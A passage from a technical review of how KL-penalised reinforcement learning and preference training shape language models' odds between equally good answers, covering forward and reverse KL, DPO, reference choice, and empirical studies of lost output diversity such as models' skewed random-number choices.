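*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the formula to prove that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. The two claims are compatible because they use "mode collapse" differently. The proof shows that if the reference gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy does too. This is a weak guarantee, since the softmax at the end of a language model gives every token some probability anyway. GX-Chen and colleagues require all good answers to keep a high probability. They consider two answers that are equally likely under the reference and differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, the better answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, which still has a positive probability but one too small for it to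 be sampled in practice.

Adding an entropy bonus of weight η to the KL penalty does change the odds between tied answers. By a formula in the 2025 paper, the optimal policy is then proportional to

π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp(r(y)/(β+η))

If the two weights are equal, odds of 100 to 1 between equally rewarded answers fall to 10 to 1.

Other training methods can widen the odds between correct answers even with a KL penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) studies a method in which a model learns from a copy of itself that is given a correct sample answer. The sample makes similar answers more likely, and samples usually resemble answers that were already common. Suppose the reference favours one correct answer over another by 3 to 1, and giving the copy a sample typically multiplies these odds by 4.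 With a KL penalty of weight 1, the paper's formula gives optimal odds of 6 to 1. An ideal policy trained on a verifiable reward would keep them at 3 to 1.

### Which tokens keep their odds

A model's probability for an answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the log-ratio for the answer is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Penalising every token therefore gives the same total penalty as penalising the whole answer.

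To find the best next token after a text s, we add up the optimal probabilities of all answers that begin with s followed by token a, and divide by the total for all answers that begin with s. The result is

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([Q*(s, a) − V*(s)] / β)

V*(s) = β log E_ref[exp(r/β) | s]

where E_ref averages over the ways in which the reference model might complete the text. If the reward comes only at the end, Q*(s, a) is simply V* for the text with token a added. Both *PITA* (2025) and *Q♯* (2025) use this expression for the soft value. It depends on each token leading to one definite next state, and it allows us to estimate the optimal policy's soft values from the reference model's own samples. Two tokens keep the reference's odds exactly when their continuations have the same soft value.

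Suppose the prompt asks for the sum of 3 and 4. The reference model begins with "It's" or "That's", each half the time. After either opening, it writes 7 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and β is 0.1.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's 7 | 1 | 30% | 49.9985% |
| That's 7 | 1 | 30% | 49.9985% |
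| It's 8 | 0 | 20% | 0.0015% |
| That's 8 | 0 | 20% | 0.0015% |

Both openings have a soft value of 0.1 × log(0.6e¹⁰ + 0.4), or 0.949, so the model still chooses between them evenly. For the digit, the reference odds of 1.5 to 1 grow by a factor of e¹⁰, to about 33,000 to 1. The opening word's entropy stays at 0.693 nats, while the digit's falls from 0.673 to 0.0003.

The soft value is well above the reference's average reward of 0.6 because the optimal policy will almost always write the right digit. The policy therefore prefers one early token over another less strongly than their average rewards suggest. If the reference continued correctly 90% of the time after "It's" and 30% of the time after "That's", the average rewards would differ by 0.6, or six times β. A gap of that size in soft values would give odds of 403 to 1. But the soft values differ by only 0.11, so the optimal odds are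 3 to 1. The policy can still write 7 after "That's", at a penalty of 0.12 instead of the 0.01 after "It's". With a low β and rewards of 1 and 0, the optimal odds between two tokens are the reference odds times the ratio of the reference's chances of finishing correctly after each.

Conversely, tokens with the same average reward under the reference can have different soft values. Suppose one token always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 1 or 0 with equal probability under the reference. If β is 0.1 and the reference gives both tokens the same probability, the optimal policy chooses the second token 74 times as often, because it can then favour continuations that lead to a reward of 1.

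Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive a token-level version of the condition behind Path Consistency Learning, with the reference model included. A token's log-ratio to the reference, multiplied by β, equals its reward plus the change in soft value that it brings about. A token that leaves the prospects of the answer unchanged keeps its reference probability. (Their action value includes β log π_ref(a|s), so when two tokens tie on it, they have equal probabilities instead of the reference's odds.)

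They looked for this pattern in a 2.8-billion-parameter language model they had trained on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one summary, about a job offer, they changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The log-ratios of the erroneous tokens stood out clearly, while those of the other tokens changed little. This is what the formula predicts, but they gave only a few examples and did not measure whether tokens with equal soft values keep their odds.

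### When the better answer is the rarer one

Two answers with different rewards are equally likely under the optimal policy if the reward gap exactly offsets the reference's preference:

r(y₂) − r(y₁) = β log [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)]

GX-Chen and colleagues give an example in which the common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, while the rarer answer has a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. Dividing the reward gap of 0.25 by the log-probability gap of 1.90 gives a crossover at a β of about 0.132. In their simulation, the preference switched between β values of 0.15 and 0.10, as the formula predicts.

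| β | Rarer answer's share of the two |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.15 | 44% |
| 0.132 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 96% |

With a KL penalty of weight β, the choice between two actions is most random when the difference in their values, divided by β, cancels the reference model's log-odds between them. If the values are equal, this happens only when the reference model gives both actions the same probability.

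If the reference gives 99.9% to one of two equally good answers, the optimal policy keeps the odds at 999 to 1. At a β of 0.1, the other answer would need a reward 0.69 higher to become equally likely, which is a large advantage on a scale from 0 to 1. What the penalty preserves therefore depends on the reference model. According to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the reference is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate example answers. If fine-tuning has narrowed the model's answers, the penalty keeps the policy close to that narrower distribution rather than the base model's.

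Ziegler and colleagues sharpened the reference model before reinforcement learning to improve the quality of the samples. They divided its logits, the scores that go into its softmax, by 0.7 or 0.5. This turned odds of 2 to 1 into 2.7 to 1 or 4 to 1, and the penalty then favoured the new odds.

### A robot with an overconfident reference

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2021) studied the problem in simulated robots in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Their reference policies imitated an expert by predicting a Gaussian distribution over actions in each state. When they trained a neural network to do this in the usual way, its predicted variance fell close to zero in states far from the demonstrations, where it had the least reason to be confident.

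A simple case shows how this affects the optimal policy. Suppose the action value has a peak at a* with curvature k, and the reference has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Multiplying the reference by the exponential of value over β gives another Gaussian, with mean

(μ₀/σ₀² + k a*/β) / (1/σ₀² + k/β)

When k is 10 and β is 0.1, the policy's mean moves 91% of the way from the reference's action to the best one if the reference variance is 0.1, but only 9% if the variance is 0.001, however poor the reference's action is.

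Learning also becomes harder, because the gradient of the penalty grows in proportion to 1/σ₀². Rudner and colleagues showed this with a reference whose mean actions achieved 60% of the best performance. They kept the means fixed and set the variance σ₀² to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. With smaller variances, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and returns stayed low or collapsed.

In another experiment, a simulated hand had to open a door. The reference policies differed only in their variances, and their shared mean actions succeeded about 80% of the time on their own. With variances from neural networks, including methods designed to measure uncertainty, the trained policies succeeded at most 20% of the time and later got worse. With variances from a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, they succeeded nearly 100% of the time. The networks' variances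 had a floor of about 0.01, so preventing extreme confidence was not enough, and the reference also had to be uncertain in the right places.

These numbers do not carry over to language models, which choose among discrete tokens, but in both settings the formula is the same whether or not the confidence is justified. The more strongly a language model wrongly favours a phrase, the larger the reward gap needed to move it away from that phrase.

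### How small preferences become large odds

In RLHF, rewards usually come from a model of human comparisons. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y₁) − r(y₂)]))

If 60% of people prefer the first of two answers, the reward gap between them is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. That is about four times the KL coefficient β when β is 0.1. If the reference model gives both answers the same probability, the optimal policy then produces the more popular answer about 58 times as often as the other. For any β, the optimal odds in this equal-probability case are the human odds raised to the power 1/β.

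| Human split | Reward gap | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 51/49 | 0.040 | 1.04 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 55/45 | 0.201 | 1.2 | 7.4 | 23,000 |
| 60/40 | 0.405 | 1.5 | 58 | 640 million |
| 80/20 | 1.386 | 4 | 1 million | 10³⁰ |

At a β of 1, the model would give the two answers in the proportions in which people prefer them. At the much lower values that developers have used, it would almost always give the answer that a modest majority prefers. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which pairs of annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. If every comparison had the same split, 68% agreement would mean that 80% of people preferred one answer and 20% the other. At a β of 0.1, the less popular answer would then appear about once in a million times. Real comparisons vary, so some would be closer than this and others more lopsided.

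The table assumes the reward model keeps the Bradley–Terry scale. Ziegler and colleagues instead rescaled their rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on samples from the reference model, which changes the effect of a given β.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains on the comparisons directly, without reinforcement learning. It starts by solving the Boltzmann formula for the reward:

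r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two of them. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the resulting loss depends only on the policy, the reference model and the human choices. Training needs no separate reward model, and the loss includes the KL penalty implicitly through the reference model.

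For a pair on which a share p of people prefer the first answer, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's log-odds exceed the reference's by

log [p / (1 − p)] / β

An even split of votes between two answers leaves the reference's odds unchanged, and a 60/40 split multiplies them by 58 at a β of 0.1, just as in RLHF. But if the data contain only one vote on a pair, the recorded split is 100/0, so the loss for that pair keeps falling as the odds grow and has no finite optimum. People may be evenly divided, but the model can learn this only if the data include enough comparisons of similar answers with opposite results.

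### When the reference moves

All these results assume that the reference stays fixed. Suppose that a developer instead trains a policy to its optimum, makes it the new reference and trains again with the same rewards. The first round multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r/β), and the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again. After K rounds,

π_K(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(K r(x, y)/β)

which is the optimal policy for the original reference with a coefficient of β/K. Five rounds at a β of 0.1 have the same effect as one round at 0.02, and raise the odds from a 60/40 preference from 58 to 1 to about 640 million to 1. Even a reward gap of 0.01 grows into odds of 148 to 1 after 50 rounds. If the gap is exactly zero, however, every round multiplies both answers by the same factor, and the original odds survive.

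The reference changes most often when the penalty is towards the previous policy, because it is then replaced at every update. Such a penalty slows learning without changing the final policy. Jaques and colleagues contrast their fixed reference with two earlier methods. The original version of Ψ-learning penalised departures from the policy of the previous iteration, and G-learning penalised departures from a uniform policy.

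| Penalty towards | Odds when rewards tie | Odds when rewards differ |
|---|---|---|
| A uniform policy | Even | Fixed by the gap and β |
| A fixed language model | The reference's odds | The reference's odds times a factor fixed by the gap and β |
| The previous policy | The starting model's odds | Grow with every update |

A reader therefore cannot tell whether near-ties will survive just from seeing "KL penalty" in a description of a training method. Some developers use no explicit penalty to the starting model. Nicolicioiu and colleagues, who point this out, still consider the formula with a fixed reference a reasonable approximation, because training starts from that model and rarely runs until it converges. The effective coefficient then depends on how long training lasts.

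### Reversing the divergence

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is known as the reverse KL. Swapping the two distributions gives the forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which averages over the reference's answers instead of the policy's. It becomes very large if the policy almost abandons something that the reference often writes. GX-Chen and colleagues show that if the reference gives some probability to an answer with the highest reward, the optimal policy under this penalty is

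π*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Equally rewarded answers keep the reference's odds here too. But a reward gap now changes the odds through a fraction instead of an exponential, so its effect is much milder.

| Choice, with β = 0.1 | Odds with reverse KL | Odds with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong digit, reference 60/40 | 33,000 to 1 | 26 to 1 |
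| Answers that people prefer 60/40, reference even | 58 to 1 | 8 to 1 |

The milder effect also preserves mistakes. Under the forward penalty, the optimal policy writes the wrong digit 3.8% of the time, compared with 0.003% under the reverse penalty. Lowering β to 0.01 reduces the forward penalty's error rate only to 0.4%, because that rate falls roughly in proportion to β.

Wu and colleagues give a general formula that covers both penalties and several others. For a broad class of divergences, the optimal probability of an answer is its reference probability times a factor that depends on the answer only through its reward. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep the same relative odds as under the reference model, whichever divergence in the class is used. The choice of divergence determines how much a difference in reward changes those odds.

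Researchers often describe the reverse KL as "mode seeking" and the forward KL as "mass covering". GX-Chen and colleagues caution that this intuition comes from fitting simple shapes, such as a single Gaussian, to complicated distributions. A flexible model can match a target with several peaks under either divergence, so the result depends on the target that the rewards, the reference and β together define. They also note that some training code may have estimated the forward KL by accident, including code for GRPO, a popular algorithm for training language models on verifiable rewards.

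The forward KL also helps to explain an odd result of DPO training, in which the preferred answers often become less likely. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the average change in log-probability, taken over the reference's own answers, is

E_ref[log (π / π_ref)] = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

which is negative for any policy that differs from the reference. In the example with the digits, the log-probability of the right one rises by 0.51 and that of the wrong one falls by 9.49, for a weighted average of −3.49. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the preferred answers first, so those are the answers it typically writes, and their average log-probability has to fall. In an experiment with Reddit summaries, preferred and rejected answers both became less likely while the gap between them widened. Without the initial fine-tuning, the average showed no clear trend.

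## Whether trained language models keep the randomness

Under a KL penalty to a fixed reference model, the optimal policy gives equally rewarded answers the same relative odds as the reference does. Language models usually go through several stages of post-training, some without such a penalty, and usually end up less varied than their base model. How much variety they lose depends on how we measure it, because a model can keep varying its wording while its answers all come to mean the same thing.

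### The first reports, 2022 to 2024

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 blog post from the AI safety company Conjecture, was an early report comparing two OpenAI models. Asked for a random integer from 0 to 100, the older model, davinci, spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42. The newer text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, strongly favoured 97. On another prompt, raising the sampling temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense. The author first blamed RLHF, but later added a correction that, according to several sources, OpenAI had not used RLHF for text-davinci-002.

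*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from early 2023, examined text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. This model did not settle on 97, and across four prompts the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the tuned models. The reply's explanation was that a KL penalty keeps entropy close to the base model's, whereas ordinary fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. OpenAI had published few training details, so the comparison could not isolate the penalty's effect. A commenter objected that token entropy might fail to detect the problem, because a model's word choices can vary at every step while every story still ends with a wedding party.

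Controlled experiments also gave mixed results. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026), Kirk and colleagues found in 2024 that RLHF made summaries less varied but did not meaningfully change the variety of responses in instruction following.

### Tokens, meanings and requested distributions

The commenter's objection has a simple mathematical form. If each text has one meaning, the entropy of a model's complete answers splits into two parts:

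H(text) = H(meaning) + H(text | meaning)

The last term is the average entropy of the wording once the meaning is fixed. Suppose one model always tells the same story but makes ten independent choices, each between two equally likely synonyms. Its texts have an entropy of 6.93 nats, all of it in the wording. Another model chooses evenly between two stories and tells each in fixed words. Its texts have an entropy of only 0.69 nats, even though it tells different stories and the first model does not.

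Some prompts ask for a particular distribution, such as a fair coin or a mixture of 70% A and 30% B. A model can then have too much entropy. The 70/30 mixture has 0.61 nats, so a fair coin flip would be too random. Researchers usually measure the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities and is 0 for a perfect match. A model that always answers A is at a distance of 0.3 from the 70/30 mixture, and a model that always picks the same number from 1 to 100 is at 0.99 from a uniform choice.

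### Uncertain tokens stay in the same places

The best evidence that reinforcement learning preserves a base model's randomness comes from Wang, Yu and colleagues' *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025). They first measured the entropy of about a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote while solving competition mathematics. More than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats, close to the entropy of an even choice between two words. The highest-entropy tokens were often words such as "however", "because" and "suppose", which set the direction of the next step.

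They then trained the Qwen3-14B base model on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward. They took the trained model's answers and computed the entropy at every position under both the base model and the trained one. The highest-entropy fifth of positions under one model overlapped 86.67% with the highest-entropy fifth under the other, compared with about 20% if the two sets were unrelated.

Wang and colleagues trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that drops the KL penalty, and used no entropy bonus, so neither can explain this match. A more likely explanation is that training started from the base model and changed it only gradually, because DAPO limits how far each update can move the policy.

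The overlap also doesn't measure the odds at each position. If a model's odds between two words changed from 3:1 to 1:3, both the entropy and the overlap would stay the same. In fact, the entropy did change, and the positions that were most uncertain in the base model tended to gain the most entropy.

Two further experiments suggest that high entropy does not mean the options are equally good. In one, Wang and colleagues changed Qwen3-8B's sampling temperature only at its most uncertain tokens. Lowering it reduced the model's scores considerably, and raising it by a moderate amount improved them. If every option at these tokens had led to a correct answer equally often, changing their probabilities would have left the average score the same. In the other, they updated the policy using only the most uncertain fifth of the tokens. For a model with 32 billion parameters, this raised accuracy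 on a 2024 mathematics competition from 55.8% to 63.5%. Using only the remaining four fifths made performance much worse.

The choices at uncertain tokens therefore seem to affect the reward. Without a regulariser, an optimal policy would stay random only where action values tie exactly, so the remaining uncertainty probably exists largely because training stopped well short of the optimum.

Average entropy can also hide changes at individual tokens. According to the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), on a visual reasoning model, average token entropy fell between steps 140 and 220 of reinforcement learning, while tokens with entropy above 6.8 became more common. In nats, 6.8 corresponds to an even choice among about 900 tokens. A sentence rarely has 900 sensible next tokens, so some of this randomness may be confusion rather than useful variety.

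### More uncertain words, fewer different answers

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in some models trained on verifiable rewards, the average entropy per token rose while the entropy of the final answers fell. These models' reasoning varied more, but they gave the same final answer more often.

Wu and colleagues' main example, ProRL, did have a KL penalty, although its developers reset the reference from time to time. Wu and colleagues gave ProRL and its starting model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at each question, depending on the benchmark. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved at least once. On puzzles about counting legs, the first version of ProRL was right 28% of the time on a single attempt, against 4% for its starting model. With 1,024 attempts per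 puzzle, the starting model solved 40% and ProRL solved 30%.

The Boltzmann formula does not predict these losses, because under a verifiable reward the optimal policy has a higher chance than the reference of answering each question correctly, even after the reference is reset. Sampling luck would still produce some losses, but at the optimum we would expect at least as many gains. So either training had not reached the optimum, or what the model learned did not carry over to the test questions.

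### Where meanings narrow

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how varied models' answers were through each stage of training. They used Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers published the checkpoints from every stage. For each prompt in 15 tasks, they sampled 16 answers and used sentence embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning.

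Two lines of models, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. The table shows how much diversity changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity left at the end | 38% | 34% |

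In the Think line, reinforcement learning restored a little of the lost diversity, mainly in code and summaries. A third group of models, RL-Zero, was trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model and kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average. But the RL-Zero models were less accurate, solving 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on a single attempt, compared with 93% for the final Think model.

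Variety in meaning and variety in wording often moved in opposite directions. In the Think models' stories, the score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Karouzos and colleagues also stopped the Think models from reasoning before they answered, to test whether the reasoning format was reducing diversity. Accuracy fell, but diversity generally did not recover.

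Some of the lost diversity came from the base model's wrong answers, which training is meant to remove. To separate this effect from the rest of the loss, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two programming tests. Correct answers therefore became more alike on most of these tasks, as well as more common.

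The Instruct line comes close to testing the theory on school mathematics problems, where an automatic check can give every correct answer the same reward. Reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on these problems. But some of the lost diversity consisted of mistakes that training eliminated, and the formula doesn't cover a run without a penalty.

The losses of variety at the first stage do not depend on rewards. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of several sizes to write stories. A separate language model labelled features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger instruction-tuned models usually wrote less varied ones. The researchers also ran supervised fine-tuning themselves.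 The more closely a model fitted the fine-tuning data, the less varied its stories became, and adding examples reduced the variety further.

But supervised fine-tuning does not have to make a model's answers less varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on people's answers to three large surveys. They measured how often two independent answers to the same question matched, and divided this by the rate for people. Three of the models started with ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers matched more often than people's did. With enough data, all four ratios came close to 1. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact matches, the ratios started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1 from both sides. Fine-tuning brings a model's variety closer to that of its data. This fits the large early loss of variety in the Think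 line, whose fine-tuning examples came from only two teacher models.

### Asking for a random number

Random numbers are a convenient test because the right distribution is known and no answer is obviously better than another. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers from each. The base models were much closer to uniform than the tuned ones, which strongly preferred 7. The base models' most common answer was already 7, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference here. The version with supervised fine-tuning alone was the least distorted of the tuned models.

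West and Potts also had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. In one game, a 70-billion-parameter model chose a hiding place, and an opponent who knew the model's probabilities searched the most likely spot. The base model's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 51 percentage points. The margin was 6 points for the best of the tuned versions and would average 71 for a player that hid at random.

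Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found an even stronger preference in OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they asked it 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 just over half the time.

They then measured how far several open models were from five requested distributions, including a fair coin and a 70/30 mixture. In OLMo-2, an earlier relative of Olmo 3, the average distance grew at every stage:

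| OLMo-2 after | Average distance from the requested distribution |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| DPO | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

Each stage built on the last, so the table does not show what DPO or reinforcement learning would have done alone. The instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, which its developers say had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, was at 0.45, compared with 0.20 for its base model, so RLHF is not necessary for the effect. Further training on code left Qwen2.5 about as accurate as before, so extra training alone does not seem to cause the loss.

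The base models saw three worked examples before each question and the tuned models did not, which could have affected the comparison. Jang and colleagues therefore kept the prompt fixed and added the tuned models' weight changes in four equal steps. The full change raised the distance from 0.236 to 0.317 in OLMo-2 with supervised fine-tuning and from 0.198 to 0.459 in Qwen2.5, so the weight changes account for much of the difference.

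GPT-4o still had the information it needed. When Jang and colleagues asked it to write out the probabilities or a list of 20 draws, its average distance from the target was 0.03, compared with 0.52 when it gave one draw at a time. For the 70/30 mixture, the requested log-odds between A and B are 0.85, but the model's were 14.75, which corresponds to odds of about 2.5 million to 1. Lowering them to the requested level would take a sampling temperature of about 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

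### Favourites that the base model did not have

Repeated sampling gives only a rough picture of the less likely numbers. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, instead calculated the probability that each model would write each number and then stop. For integers from 1 to 30, all 15 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models became less uniform after tuning. Five of them show the range:

| Model | Distance from uniform, base | Distance from uniform, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
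|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

The most likely number stayed the same after tuning in only three of the 15 pairs, so tuning usually did more than sharpen the base model's distribution. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 a probability of 0.178, more than five times its fair share, while the tuned version almost never chose 17 and gave 15 a probability of 0.993. Changing the temperature cannot reverse the order of probabilities in this way. The tuned models also shared patterns that the base models lacked. When the range went up to 100, the typical base model gave multiples of 10 (other than 100 itself) 92% of their fair share, while the typical tuned model gave them almost no probability.

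The prompts again differed somewhat. The base models continued a short list of examples, while the tuned models answered in a chat format with the reply already begun. This difference alone seems unlikely to explain gemma-3-4b's rise from 3% to 99.96% on the number 17.

Recent commercial models also have difficulty with other kinds of random choice. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked seven models to choose at random among options designed to be equivalent, 50 times for each of 200 items. On English items with images, Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices had only 6.8% of the maximum entropy. On text items, Kimi K2.5's choices had 78% in English and 18% in Chinese. The study had no base models for comparison, so it cannot show how much of this difficulty came from post-training.

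### Do these results contradict the formula?

To test the formula's prediction, we need to know the rewards, the reference model and the KL coefficient. None of these studies measured whether the answers they compared had equal rewards.

A reward model may score random numbers slightly differently, although equal rewards seem plausible because 17 is no better an answer than 18. Suppose the tuned gemma-3-4b were the optimal policy with its base model as the reference. The log-odds of 17 against all other numbers rose by 11.3, so with a β of 0.02, a reward advantage of about 0.23 for 17 would produce that rise. Gemma's actual training was more complicated, but the example shows that the formula allows even a collapse to one number if the rewards differ slightly.

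Models describe distributions better than they sample from them, and one reason may be that each reply is rewarded on its own. A single reply is enough to check a written list of probabilities, but not to check whether the model would give other numbers on other occasions.

The choice of reference model matters just as much, since fine-tuning has often already reduced that model's diversity. When reinforcement learning began in Olmo 3, the Think model had about 34% of the base model's diversity left and the Instruct model about 39%. In OLMo-2, the distance from the requested distributions rose by 0.206 in total, 0.175 of it before reinforcement learning. Comparing a finished model with its base model therefore mostly measures the effects of the training before reinforcement learning.

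A direct test would start from a fine-tuned model and a set of prompts that each have several answers with exactly the same reward. Researchers would train the model with a fixed reference and a known β, then compare the odds between those answers before and after. They would also need to measure the odds during training, because the formula describes only the optimum, and a model can stop producing an answer long before reaching it.

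## Why equally good answers lose their share in training

Under a KL penalty to a fixed reference model, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers, but trained language models often do not. One possible reason is that equally good answers get unequal rewards, because the people whose choices train the reward model prefer familiar text. Another is that training stops before reaching the optimum, or drifts away from it, even when the rewards are exactly equal.

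### A reward that favours familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call people's preference for conventional text typicality bias. They base the idea on findings from psychology. People tend to like what they have met before, to judge text that is easy to read as more truthful, and to accept ideas that fit their existing beliefs with less scrutiny. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the learned reward as

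r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + κ log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality, κ is the strength of the bias and ε(x) is a term that depends only on the prompt. The reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, since a model trained on a vast amount of text gives conventional text a high probability.

To find the optimal policy, we put this reward into the Boltzmann formula. The exponential of κ log π_ref(y|x)/β is π_ref(y|x) raised to the power κ/β, and ε(x) cancels because it is the same for every answer. The result is

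π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + κ/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

If two answers have the same real quality, training multiplies their log-odds under the reference by 1 + κ/β. Suppose the reference splits 60/40 between them and κ/β is 5. Multiplying the log-odds by 6 raises the odds to the sixth power, so 1.5 to 1 becomes 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1. The more familiar answer's share rises from 60% to 92%.

A slight preference among people is enough to cause this. If β is 0.1 and κ/β is 5, then κ is 0.5, and the reward gap between the two answers is 0.5 × log 1.5, or 0.20. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of that size means that 55% of people prefer the more familiar answer.

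The effect can also occur without any mistake in training. A reward model that predicts people's choices perfectly will reproduce their bias, and Skobelev and colleagues point out that the effect persists as the amount of preference data increases. Lowering β would not change the odds between truly tied answers, but with this bias it raises the exponent. A larger exponent never changes which answer is most likely, and two answers that are equally likely under the reference policy stay equally likely however strong the bias is.

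### How strong the bias is

Zhang and colleagues estimated κ from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. It predicts which answer was rated more helpful from the difference in average log-probability per token. The estimate of κ was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 Base did, with standard errors of 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had odds of 1.42 or 1.47 to 1 of being rated more helpful, depending on the base model used. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, the estimates fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

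They also found that five smaller base models gave the preferred answer in a pair a higher probability than the rejected one 51.6% to 61.7% of the time across four preference datasets. This is weaker evidence, because the preferred answers may have been better. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 chose the preferred answers instead of people.

The HelpSteer comparison has a milder form of the same problem. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or more complete, and clear writing may also be more probable under a base model. Some of the estimated bias could therefore reflect real differences in quality.

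Another difficulty is that the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimate uses the average per token. For two answers of n tokens each, a per-token weight of κ gives an exponent of only 1 + κ/(nβ). The table shows what happens to a 60/40 split when κ is 0.57.

| Tokens in each answer | Odds at β = 0.1 | Odds at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 to 1 | 160,000 to 1 |
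| 10 | 1.9 to 1 | 4.8 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |

The bias would be overwhelming if this value of κ applied to one-token answers such as random numbers, but it would hardly matter between two particular 100-token texts with a 60/40 split.

Long answers can still become more conventional as a group. In the HelpSteer pairs with equal correctness, one standard deviation was about 0.62 nats per token, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.35. Suppose the reference model writes conventional and unusual stories equally often, because each unusual story is less likely but there are more of them. If the two kinds differ by 0.62 nats per token, the optimal policy at a β of 0.1 writes conventional stories about 33 times as often as unusual ones. But HelpSteer contains rated answers from assistants, so the bias in judgements of stories could be stronger or weaker.

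### How an update changes entropy

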